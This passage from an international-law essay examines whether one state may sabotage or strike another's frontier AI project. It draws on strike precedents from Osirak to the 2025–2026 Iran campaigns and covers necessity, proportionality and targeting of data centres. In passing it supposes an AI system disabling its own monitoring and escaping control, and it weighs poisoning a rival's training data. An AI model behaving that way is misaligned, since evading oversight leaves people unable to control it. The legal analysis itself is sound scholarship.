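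They compare such a system to a chess engine, which may choose a move no human understands because it has calculated further ahead. They are particularly interested in influence operations, such as propaganda that destabilizes an adversary over many years, and suggest that states may already accept some early action of that kind. But they call their conclusion "highly provocative" and acknowledge that the law does not generally allow preemptive force today.

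The chess comparison also shows the weakness of the proposal. Chess players can see the whole board and the rules never change, but A cannot see B's laboratory, cannot be sure of its leaders' intentions, and has no past catastrophes of this kind from which to estimate the odds. A forecasting system might make A's 10 percent estimate more precise without making it more reliable, and B could run its own forecast and again get 0.1 percent. Governments would then have to decide which forecast to believe, and if A could not explain how its system reached its answer, it would have little evidence to present to the Security Council.

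## Strikes on suspected weapons programs, 1981 to 2026

States have several times attacked a foreign weapons program that had not yet produced a weapon, while its owner denied that it was dangerous. The main cases are in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Much like A, the attackers feared a capability that was still developing, expected it to become harder to stop, and could not prove that its owner had decided to attack them.

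### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start operating. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government believed Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for nuclear bombs and might drop them on Israel. The government said it could not wait, because bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. This was an early form of the last-window argument. Its deadline came from the risks of striking later, since nobody knew when, or whether, Iraq would attack.

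Iraq said the reactor was for peaceful research. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, had found no violation. Israel, which had not joined the treaty, answered that Iraq could deceive the inspectors.

Israel told the Security Council that it had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in self-defense. On June 19, 1981, the Council unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487 as a "clear violation" of the Charter, called it a serious threat to the inspection system and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. Britain's ambassador, borrowing Webster's words from the *Caroline* dispute, said there had been no "instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defence".

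The United States voted for the resolution, but American officials gave two different reasons. *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (Just Security, 2026), by a former State Department lawyer, quotes the American view that the military capacity to destroy another state is not in itself "a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". In the Council, Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick said that her government's judgment rested solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. Under the first reason, no state may bomb a reactor merely because of what it could produce. A would find the second far more useful, because it implies that Israel might have been free to bomb Osirak after more diplomacy.

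Later research partly supports both sides. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret program to enrich uranium for a bomb, so Israel had good reason to distrust Saddam Hussein. But the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. She also found that the raid had pushed Saddam to commit to the secret program. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

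### The 2002 doctrine and the invasion of Iraq

In its National Security Strategy of September 2002, President George W. Bush's administration proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to enemies who might use terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. It claimed a right to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The administration called this preemption, but much of what it described was preventive force.

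The formal legal case for the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 rested on Security Council resolutions, although the invasion looked like the first use of the doctrine. The Council had authorized force against Iraq in 1990, after Iraq occupied Kuwait. In 1991 it set the terms of the ceasefire, which required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, the Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its duties and gave it a final opportunity to comply. The United States, Britain and Australia argued that Iraq's continuing breach revived the 1990 authorization. France, Russia and China held that only the Council could decide to use force again, and most international lawyers agreed with them.

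The former State Department lawyer stresses in Just Security that Washington did not rely on preventive self-defense. In its letter to the Council, Washington described the invasion as a step to defend the United States against a threat from Iraq, but its main argument was about the resolutions. In confidential advice that March, Lord Goldsmith, Britain's attorney general, told Prime Minister Tony Blair that international law did not recognize a broad right to use force against future dangers. The war most associated with preventive self-defense therefore gave the doctrine little legal support.

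The attackers also wrongly believed that Iraq had kept chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear program. Iraq denied both claims. On March 7, 2003, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. Hans Blix, who led the search for the other weapons, said he needed some more months. The invasion began less than two weeks later. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no active nuclear program, though Saddam had hoped to resume work once sanctions ended.

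Even if the 2003 legal argument were sound, A could not use it, because the Security Council has never authorized force against B or ordered B to limit its AI project.

### Syria, 2007

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al Kibar in eastern Syria. Israeli and American intelligence agencies believed it housed a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help, that could produce plutonium. Syria called it a disused military building and quickly cleared the site. The IAEA had known nothing about the building, and ElBaradei complained that Israel had bombed it before raising questions about it. Inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

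Israel's factual case was stronger in Syria than in Iraq, but the strike contributed little to the law. Israel offered no legal justification and did not officially admit the bombing until 2018. Apart from Syria and North Korea, hardly any government protested. Some writers treat this silence as approval, but Israel had made no legal claim for other governments to accept or reject, and at first they did not know what it had bombed. Arab governments that distrusted Syria may also have been glad that the building was destroyed.

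### Iran, June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025. The United States joined on June 22 with strikes on nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and has long denied that it wants nuclear weapons.

The evidence concerned enriched uranium. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, the kind needed for bombs, and enrichment raises that share by removing the others. If a plant removes 988 of the other 993 atoms, the share rises to about 60 percent. Removing another four brings it close to the 90 percent that weapon designers want, so a country with 60 percent uranium has already done most of the enrichment work. A now-defunct 2015 agreement had limited Iran to 3.67 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

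The IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms, according to the Associated Press report *UN nuclear watchdog board 'reports' Iran to the UN Security Council* in Hindustan Times. That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency's rule of thumb is 25 kilograms per bomb, so Iran had enough for roughly ten if it enriched the material further. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, also spoke of as many as ten bombs, but added that this did not mean Iran had a weapon.

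Israel's representative told the Security Council on June 13 that Iran had enriched uranium beyond any civilian need, obstructed inspectors, and developed trigger mechanisms and warhead plans, according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. Part of this account had support from the IAEA, whose board had found on June 12 that Iran breached its inspection duties by not cooperating with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. But Grossi said on June 17 that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one.

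In a letter of June 27, the United States justified its own strikes as collective self-defense of Israel. That argument works only if Israel had suffered an armed attack or at least faced an imminent one. In Just Security's *Assessing the U.S. Article 51 Letter for the Attack on Iran* (2025), the same former State Department lawyer objected that Washington had not identified the Iranian attack it relied on. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) went further and called both countries' strikes manifest violations of the Charter, because Iran was neither carrying out an armed attack nor about to begin one.

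Marko Milanovic made the objection that matters most for A in a post on EJIL: Talk! on the first day of the war. He was willing to consider a broad reading of imminence, but even that required evidence that Iran had committed itself to attacking Israel with a nuclear weapon once it had one, and he saw little. Iran's large stock of uranium showed its capability, and its breach of inspection duties was grounds for suspicion, but neither proved that it had decided to attack.

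Governments were divided. The leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. In July, the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, China, India, Russia and South Africa, condemned the strikes as a violation of international law. President Emmanuel Macron of France said that neutralizing Iran's nuclear sites might be legitimate, given France's aims, but that the American strikes had no legal framework.

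### The campaign of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The declared US aims were to destroy Iran's missiles, missile production and navy, and to ensure that it never had nuclear weapons. Some of these aims had little to do with a suspected nuclear weapons program, so the campaign is a less exact precedent than Osirak for an attack on a single project.

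In the United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative*, Ambassador Michael Waltz told the Security Council that his country was defending itself, its forces in the region and Israel. He accused Iran of expanding missile production to shield the rebuilding of its nuclear program. He argued that any assessment of imminence had to take account of decades of Iranian hostility, going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979, and wrote that the United States had exhausted peaceful measures. *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026) reported that Israel sent the Council its own letter invoking Article 51.

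Iran called the strikes "open armed aggression", and its ambassador said they met none of the criteria for self-defense, according to L'Orient Today's *At the UN, Tehran condemns strikes on Iran*. Iran claimed self-defense for its own missile and drone attacks on Israel, American forces and targets in Gulf states, including data centers. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) argues that Iran's first response, against Israeli military installations and American forces, fell within Article 51 because the attack on Iran was clearly grave enough to count as an armed attack. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) condemns the American and Israeli campaign as a war of aggression but also treats Iran's attacks on its neighbors as unlawful.

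The public evidence of an imminent threat was thin. Shortly before the war, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Iran was not enriching uranium but was trying to reach the point where it could. The director of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned in March and wrote that Iran had posed no imminent threat. Omani mediators said technical talks were due to continue the following week. A former State Department lawyer cites all three statements in Just Security and calls the campaign a "war of choice".

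The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *The February 28 Joint Kinetic Operation* (2026) defends the strikes as lawful preemptive self-defense against an imminent Iranian threat. In *After Iran, international law no longer fits reality*, the American law professor Julian Ku finds plausible arguments for their legality in the long series of attacks by Iranian-backed militias, the "unwilling or unable" doctrine and changing state practice. His first two arguments rest on attacks that had already happened, and B's laboratory has not carried out any attacks.

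Later events did not settle what Iran intended. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump signed an agreement in June 2026 under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions. The truce soon collapsed, according to Pakistan Times' *Trump says Iran wants to end war*. In October Grossi said he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged nuclear sites, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. This is only weak evidence against the fear of rapid rebuilding, because his inspectors had no access to those sites and Iran could have been working elsewhere. By early December the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

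### The argument that the war had already begun

A state already fighting a lawful defensive war need not prove before every strike that another attack is imminent. Reed Rubinstein, the US State Department's legal adviser, based the fullest American defense of the 2026 campaign on this idea. The department published it on April 21 as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026).

Rubinstein holds Iran responsible for militia attacks on American forces, including more than 100 between 2021 and 2024, and cites the missiles and drones that Iran launched directly at Israel in April and October 2024. In his view, these attacks had created armed conflicts between Iran and both the United States and Israel by June 2025 at the latest. The fighting stopped that month, but he argues that the conflict continued because the pause was unstable and all sides kept preparing for more fighting. He therefore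 treats the February 2026 campaign as part of the existing conflict. On this theory, the United States did not have to show that an Iranian attack was imminent or apply the tests of necessity and proportionality again, though he thinks it would pass them.

Yoram Dinstein rejected preventive self-defense but justified Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor on the ground that Israel and Iraq were still at war. Iraq had joined the Arab war against Israel in 1948 and never signed an armistice. Israel did not base its defense of the raid on that argument, and the UN Security Council condemned the raid.

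*On the State Department Memorandum* (2026), the former State Department lawyer's reply to Rubinstein in Just Security, points out that Trump declared an "Official END" to the war in June 2025 and that the State Department listed it that October among the wars he had ended. Its most important legal objection is that Rubinstein mixes the law on when a state may resort to force with the law that protects prisoners, civilians and the wounded once fighting starts. The second applies very easily, perhaps after the capture of a single soldier, because people need protection from the first shot. If so small an incident also released a state from the limits on resorting to force, those limits would mean little. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but this did not make Russia's 2022 invasion lawful.

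Rubinstein relies on a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, one of his predecessors, but Egan was describing a state that had lawfully gone to war in self-defense against an armed group. Rubinstein would still have to show that an Iranian armed attack started the conflict. Militia attacks count only if Iran sent the militias or was substantially involved in the attacks, and supplying weapons is not enough. Iran's 2024 barrages are his best evidence because Iranian forces fired them, though each followed Israeli attacks on Iranian targets or on Iran's allies. Even if both barrages were unlawful armed attacks, the second ended 16 months before the 2026 campaign. Force that late looks more like punishment or prevention than defense, unless more attacks were coming. Just Security finds that Rubinstein's account includes no Iranian attack on either country after June 2025.

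In a footnote, Rubinstein makes a different argument, which A could easily borrow. He writes that no state should have to wait until a declared enemy has a nuclear missile ready to launch, and that the last effective opportunity to protect civilians comes before the enemy "obtains a nuclear weapon and the ability to attack with it". This is the last-window reading without its usual condition that the enemy has committed itself to an attack. Rubinstein relies instead on Iran's repeated calls for Israel's destruction, but B has made no such threats. The footnote is also weak evidence that Washington regards the argument as law, because Rubinstein states in the main text that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence".

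A could not rely on the theory of an existing war, because it has never fought B. But if the theory became accepted law, rival AI powers would have an incentive to keep old conflicts legally open. A government could cite one exchange of destructive cyberattacks, claim that the conflict had never properly ended, and bomb a data center two years later without showing that an attack was imminent.

### Whether the rule has loosened

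The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel in 1981, but in March 2026 it condemned Iran's attacks on Gulf states in a resolution that did not mention the United States or Israel (UN Security Council, 2026). Thirteen members voted for the resolution and 135 countries sponsored it. Iran's ambassador called the vote a "blatant misuse" of the Council, according to AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026).

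The resolution is poor evidence that governments quietly accepted the first strikes. It addressed Iran's attacks on countries such as Bahrain and Qatar, and a government could condemn those while thinking that the United States had also broken the law. China's ambassador said it abstained because the text did not fully reflect the conflict's root cause. A Russian draft urging all parties to stop fighting received only four of the nine votes it needed (Global Issues, *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*, 2026). The United States could also have vetoed any resolution condemning its own strikes. In 1981 it was willing to condemn an ally, so the difference between the Council's responses in 1981 and 2026 is partly due to who attacked and who held a veto.

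Governments' individual statements are better evidence, and they are mixed. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, supported the United States for "acting to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon". This is the clearest sign of acceptance because he endorsed the preventive purpose itself, but his statement was political and set out no legal rule. In a joint statement, France, Germany and Britain condemned Iran's retaliation and urged it to negotiate, but did not comment directly on the strikes, according to Asia Pacific Report's *Neither preemptive nor legal* (2026). According to the former State Department lawyer, Spain, and at first Britain, restricted military cooperation with the United States to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal. Britain's restrictions make it harder to read the joint statement as British consent to the strikes.

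Two Israeli law professors, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, think the mild or supportive Western reactions reflect general dissatisfaction with the law on force, according to *Aggression, Plain and Simple*. They ask in the title of their article whether the world is returning to "illegal but legitimate", a phrase from the debate over NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, or to a law of self-preservation. Macron's 2025 remarks fit the first description, but a leader who calls a strike illegal and excusable is not claiming that the law allows it.

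The attackers' explanations also count against a new rule allowing force before a danger is imminent. Israel came closest to claiming a right to destroy a developing weapon, in 1981 and again in 2025. The United States relied on old Security Council resolutions in 2003, on Israel's right of self-defense in 2025 and on an existing war in 2026. These governments interpreted the recognized exceptions very broadly, but they did not openly claim that force is lawful before a danger is imminent. By the reasoning of *Nicaragua*, such appeals to recognized exceptions confirm the existing rule.

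Scholarly opinion is more one-sided. Hamilton (2026), in *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran*, calls the February strikes an unequivocal violation of the Charter, and Milanovic told Middle East Eye that his earlier argument against the strikes still applied. According to Opinio Juris, the Charter has never allowed preventive self-defense. Scholars do not make customary law, but their near agreement makes it hard to argue that the law had already changed by 2026.

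The rule against preventive force therefore survives, though a powerful state now faces weaker consequences for breaking it. If A bombed B's data center and had strong allies, it could expect some to say nothing and a few to applaud. A would still have to justify the bombing, because the burden of justification falls on the state that uses force (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). If more governments expressed their support in legal terms, as Albanese did, the rule could begin to change.

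### Nuclear evidence and AI evidence

Outsiders could judge the attackers' claims in these cases because a system for checking nuclear programs already existed. Nothing comparable exists for AI.

| What outsiders need to know | Nuclear program | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| What the state has promised | Not to build weapons, and to declare its nuclear material | Nothing comparable under any treaty |
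| Who checks | IAEA inspectors, if the state admits them | The developer, its government and any testers they invite |
| What the checkers can measure | Kilograms of uranium and the level of enrichment | Chips, electricity, computing operations and test results |
| Which level signals danger | About 90 percent enrichment, and about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb | No agreed level |
| How easily the owner can hide a copy | With difficulty, because making more material takes large plants | Easily, because the finished system is a set of files |

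States can agree that a treaty has been breached even if they disagree about the danger. Governments that disagreed about whether Iran wanted a bomb could still agree that it owed the inspectors answers about uranium traces. Such a breach does not justify force, but it gives other states a reason to impose sanctions and complain to the Security Council. A and B have no comparable treaty, so B could refuse to tell A anything about its training runs without breaking a specific promise, though A might accuse it of neglecting the more general duty to assess and consult.

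The amount of computation used to train a system is the most natural candidate for a measurable quantity. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers who cross that threshold have extra duties but do not have to stop the project, and countries outside the EU have not accepted it as a stopping point. Two AI systems trained with equal computation may also differ greatly in what they can do and how well their makers control them, whereas a kilogram of uranium-235 has the same physical properties in any country. Better training methods can produce a more capable system with less computation, so a fixed limit would become outdated.

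Measurement did not settle the nuclear disputes either. Everyone knew roughly how much uranium Iran had in June 2025, but they still disagreed about whether it would build a bomb or use one, and no instrument can detect that kind of decision. If A fears loss of control, B's intentions matter less, and a good test might reveal more about the danger than measuring uranium could. If engineers watched B's present system disable its own monitoring, that would be direct evidence of the kind of behavior A fears. But B would hold the results, and they would describe the present system, while A's 10 percent estimate concerns a successor that does not exist yet.

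Outside inspectors also gave other governments an independent source of information. In 2003 the inspectors doubted American and British claims about Iraq's nuclear program, and those doubts turned out to be right. In Syria the inspectors knew nothing about the site until after the bombing, and then largely confirmed what the attacker had believed. In a dispute over an AI project, A would base its claim on its intelligence and B would base its answer on its own tests, with no third party that both had agreed to trust.

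Bombing can destroy the evidence as well as the program. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started (Weiss, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, 2026). The inspectors have never seen the plant. In November 2026 the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about it (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency could no longer say where Iran's highly enriched uranium was, or rule out that Iran had diverted it. That month the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran said it would not admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and its conditions had been met.

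A strike on the data center might likewise leave A knowing less about B's system. A could not be sure it had destroyed every copy, and B would have little reason to let anyone inspect. B could resume work somewhere A's spies had not found, with weaker safety checks because it was in a hurry.

Inspections can also make a target feel less safe. According to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*, the June 2025 campaign against Iran began a day after the IAEA's board found the country noncompliant, and the February 2026 campaign began a day after the agency reported renewed activity near the bombed sites. The timing does not prove that the agency's findings caused the attacks, which must have taken much longer to plan. Still, Iran warned Western governments in September 2026 against turning the agency into a tool of war. The board referred Iran to the Security Council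 anyway, by 23 votes out of 35. About a week later, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the Council's expert panel on Iran, according to *Russia, China veto US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. B's government could conclude that if it gives A test results that show a problem, it may get help fixing the problem, or it may give A both a justification for an attack and a target.

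## Whether sabotage would be necessary and proportionate

If a state can prove that another state is about to commit an armed attack against it, it may use force only if nothing milder would protect it (necessity) and the force is not excessive (proportionality). Under the International Court of Justice's 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, both conditions apply to destructive malware as well as missiles.

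### Alternatives to force

The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018), written by a committee of scholars and practitioners, takes Webster's phrase "no choice of means" to require that force be the only effective defense. A country under a barrage of missiles, for example, need not stop to negotiate. The international lawyer Marco Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, adds that the defender need not have tried every alternative, as long as it could reasonably expect the untried ones to fail. Before responding, the defender should normally demand that the attack stop, unless the demand would be pointless.

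The International Court looked for such a complaint in *Oil Platforms*. The United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines and attacks on shipping, but there was no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the platforms it later destroyed. The Court took this as a sign that the United States had not considered the attacks on the platforms necessary. A should therefore raise B's project with B before bombing the data center, and 90 days give A time to do more than that.

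| Alternative | What A could do | When A could reasonably rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Show B the evidence and ask it to stop | B has already refused, or would use the warning to hide the project |
| Inspection | Propose that neutral experts test B's present system | B refuses, or no test could reveal the danger in time |
| Technical exchange | Offer B its safety methods, or a pause by both states | B refuses, or the methods would not work on B's system |
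| Sanctions | Cut off chips, finance or trade | B already has what it needs and can bear the cost for 90 days |
| Security Council | Ask for a resolution that stops the project | A veto is certain, or the Council's measures do not work |

A does not have to wait for the Security Council if a veto has blocked it from acting. Both the International Law Association and Roscini hold that the Council suspends the right of self-defense only by taking effective measures. A would therefore keep its right if the Council merely condemned B's plan, but would have no need for force if the Council got B to stop and admit inspectors.

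Roscini also counts cyber defenses among the alternatives. If A expects B's system to attack its power grid, A could disconnect the grid's controls from outside networks. That would help less against a system that could harm A in many other ways.

A might also be able to sabotage the project without using force. If it could gain six months by corrupting B's training data, it could hardly claim that a missile strike was its only effective option. The risk that corrupted data would make the system more dangerous is a good reason to reject that method, but not to reject every method milder than a missile strike.

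A also cannot strengthen its case by delaying. If its diplomats stay silent for 80 of the 90 days, B can argue that A created the emergency itself. No international court has decided such a case, but a judge considering what A could reasonably have done would probably look at all 90 days.

### Whether a delay is enough

Force that cannot protect A is not an effective defense, but a defender does not have to be sure of success. Kuwait's army could not stop Iraq's invasion in 1990, yet its resistance was plainly self-defense. Kuwait was resisting an attack already under way, however, while A would be starting the fighting, so A would have to explain more fully what its force would achieve.

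Sabotaging an AI project may only delay it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a state can rebuild a destroyed data center, move the training elsewhere, spread the work over many sites, or put its computers underground. The model's weights are files, so a copy in another city would survive the strike. A commenter on the article replied that states can still cripple any project that needs vast, centralized computing, and expected fully automated AI research to take months and to be visible enough to disrupt.

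Whether sabotage would be necessary and proportionate may depend on timing. B may need one enormous data center to create the successor but far fewer computers to run it. In that case, a strike before day 0 could cause a long delay, while the same strike a month later might achieve very little.

Suppose the strike delays B by six months. B would then take its step in nine months, at about the time A expects to reach the same point. The strike would have erased B's lead but only postponed the 10 percent risk. B might use the extra time to make the system safer and cut the risk to 4 percent, or it might resume in secret with fewer checks and raise the risk to 15 percent.

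Iran shows how attacks that only delay a program can lead to more attacks. According to Opinio Juris, early American intelligence assessments found that the June 2025 strikes had probably set Iran's nuclear program back by only months. The Pentagon later estimated closer to two years. The United States and Israel attacked again after eight months. If every delay justified another strike, A could keep bombing B's research indefinitely. The International Law Association committee accepted that a state that has been attacked may act to prevent further attacks, but not that it may wage all-out war to destroy its enemy.

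International courts have not decided whether merely delaying a project can satisfy the necessity requirement. A's case would be much stronger if A could name something the delay would make possible, such as an inspection that B had accepted but could not complete by day 0, rather than only a general hope that six more months will help.

### What A's own project does to its claim

Suppose A intends to take the same step once its own project is ready, with the same 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and a strike would end B's project for good. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both projects avoid catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. The risk of at least one catastrophe is 19 percent without the strike and 10 percent with it. A would have used force to remove less than half of the risk, and would still be creating the rest, which it could remove by stopping its own work.

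A would have difficulty calling the strike the only means of avoiding the danger, because if both governments stopped, neither project would pose a risk and nobody would need to use force. Under the established rule that force must be the only effective means, A must be able to explain why it did not offer to pause along with B, or why it reasonably expected B to refuse.

The claim that A's project deprives it of the right of self-defense altogether goes further, and is so far only an argument. The plea of necessity expressly excludes a state that contributed to the situation, but the law of self-defense has no equivalent condition. In its resolution on the Osirak raid, the Security Council also called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under international safeguards, but it did not say that Israel had lost the right to defend itself because of its nuclear program.

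Whether A's own AI project weakens its claim of self-defense also depends on what A fears. If B plans to use its system to attack A, the claim is no weaker because A has a similar system, just as a state invaded by tanks may defend itself even if it has tanks of its own. If A fears an accident that would harm everyone, its own project does weaken the claim, because that project also threatens the people A says it is protecting.

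A might reply that its methods are safer. If its own project carried a 1 percent risk, the strike would reduce the combined risk from 10.9 percent to 1 percent. Outsiders would want evidence for the lower figure and would ask why A had not shared its methods with B. A's case would be strongest if it had offered B the methods and a joint pause, B had refused both, and A had stopped its own project anyway. If A resumed racing the day after the strike, other governments would suspect that it had wanted the lead.

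### Two measures of proportionality

Some lawyers judge proportionality by comparing the defender's force with the attack that prompted it. The Court did something similar in *Oil Platforms*. After a mine struck the *Samuel B. Roberts*, killing nobody, the United States destroyed two Iranian frigates, other vessels and aircraft, and oil platforms. The Court held that this response was not proportionate.

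Most scholars instead compare the force used with the force needed to stop the attack. Roscini prefers this approach because a strict comparison of damage could deny a state the only defense that works. The amount of damage still matters as evidence, since a very large response to a small attack may have an aim other than defense. Lawyers also consider how long the operation lasts, how far it spreads, and which targets and weapons the defender chooses. In 2005 the Court found that Uganda's seizure of Congolese airports and towns hundreds of kilometers from its border was a disproportionate response to cross-border raids.

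Scholars disagree about whether force can be necessary and still be disproportionate. The International Law Association committee thought it could, and would weigh the harm the force causes against the defensive aim. David Kretzmer, whom Roscini quotes, thinks proportionality in self-defense is "purely a question" of whether the force was necessary. If A could stop B only by destroying a power station that serves a large city, A could meet Kretzmer's test more easily than the committee's.

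If A acted before an attack, it would have to predict the damage rather than measure it. Roscini requires a reasonable expectation, beyond mere speculation, of how the attack would unfold and what effects it would have. A can describe a hostile shutdown of its grid in some detail, but it may have no clear account of how an uncontrollable AI system would cause a catastrophe.

### When survival is at stake

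A claim that everyone might die makes both measures hard to apply. If the catastrophe would kill about 8 billion people, A's 10 percent estimate implies 800 million expected deaths, B's 0.1 percent implies 8 million, and a chance of one in a million implies 8,000. A strike that killed 500 people would look small even on estimates far below B's, so comparing the damage would rule out almost no strikes.

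Allowing whatever force is needed to stop the danger does not set a firm limit, because the force needed can keep growing. If copies of the weights survive the first strike, A may decide that it needs to destroy every large computer in B, and then computers in other countries. Courts have not used expected deaths as a test for self-defense. If they did, the government that predicted the most deaths would have the most freedom to use force.

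The 1996 opinion is the closest the International Court of Justice has come to this problem. The judges split seven to seven, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui broke the tie with his casting vote. The Court concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not say whether their use would be lawful in an "extreme circumstance of self-defence" that threatened a state's survival. Three of the seven dissenting judges had also rejected the finding that there was no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons.

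A could point out that the Court recognized every state's right to survival and linked it to self-defense. But under the opinion, a threat to survival is no substitute for an armed attack. The Court held unanimously that nuclear force is unlawful if it fails to meet all the requirements of Article 51. It did not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons when it is already entitled to defend itself and is close to destruction. Roscini at one point says the Court found that it may, which goes further than the Court did.

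The opinion could also help B. If A launched a campaign against B's power supply and computing industry, B might believe that its own survival was at stake.

### The power cut and the missile strike

A power cut that affects only the data center is easier to call proportionate than a missile strike, because it may hurt nobody and B can restore the supply. But B might lose only a day's work, because data centers usually have backup power and developers save copies of a model during training. To delay the project by months, A would have to cut the power repeatedly or destroy equipment that is hard to replace. Either would make the operation longer and more damaging, particularly if hospitals and water plants used the same supply.

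Timing can reverse this judgment. If B's system began to escape on day 0 and still depended on one site, a cut lasting a few hours might stop it. If B could not or would not turn the system off itself, A would have a much better claim that the force was necessary and limited.

A missile strike would probably cause a longer delay, but it would also do more harm. It could kill engineers, guards and people nearby, and A might first have to attack B's air defenses. Those attacks would also count in assessing proportionality. In *Oil Platforms* the International Court of Justice refused to judge the destruction of the platforms apart from the whole American operation that day. The Court also held in 1996 that states must consider environmental damage when they assess necessity and proportionality.

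If A and B have nuclear weapons, the greatest harm from sabotage may come from escalation. Some governments told the Court in 1996 that nuclear escalation was so likely that a nuclear response could never be proportionate. The Court did not try to measure that risk, but it told states considering a nuclear response to bear it in mind. Although the Court was not discussing conventional missiles or malware, if proportionality includes the harm a defensive act is likely to cause, the assessment should include any serious chance of nuclear retaliation, whatever weapon A uses first.

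Cyberattacks also carry some of this risk. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States indicated in its 2018 nuclear policy that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Quietly cutting power to one site is less likely to provoke a nuclear response than a strike on B's territory, but B might mistake a wide blackout for the start of a larger attack.

Suppose A thinks a missile strike would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 percent to 8 percent but carry a 3 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. If the two disasters are equally bad, the strike would increase the total danger even by A's own estimates. If B's figure of 0.1 percent is right, a strike could remove at most 0.1 percentage points of risk, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of nuclear war would cancel that benefit. The comparison is rough because a nuclear war might kill fewer people than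 the catastrophe A fears, but an honest assessment by A would still have to include the danger of striking along with the danger of waiting.

### Data centers as targets in war

Even when a state may lawfully use force, each target must also be lawful. Once A attacks B, the law of armed conflict applies to both sides, regardless of which one started the war unlawfully. Under Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Some major powers have not joined the protocol, but states widely accept this definition as customary law.

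A data center that processes intelligence or selects targets for B's army could meet the definition, but one that only trains an experimental system probably could not, because the system does not yet contribute to any fighting. An expert quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* used similar reasoning about an Iranian nuclear site, which had no role in the fighting and would hold no weapons for months or years. A might answer that "purpose" includes intended future use, but it would then need evidence that B meant to use the system militarily, and fear of an accident would not be enough.

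Self-defense law and the law of armed conflict can differ on whether an attack is lawful. Some scholars think that self-defense may permit an attack on a civilian object if nothing else would stop the enemy's attack. Roscini explains that the law of armed conflict would still forbid it. A state could therefore commit a war crime by bombing a civilian AI laboratory, even if it showed that this was the only way to protect its people.

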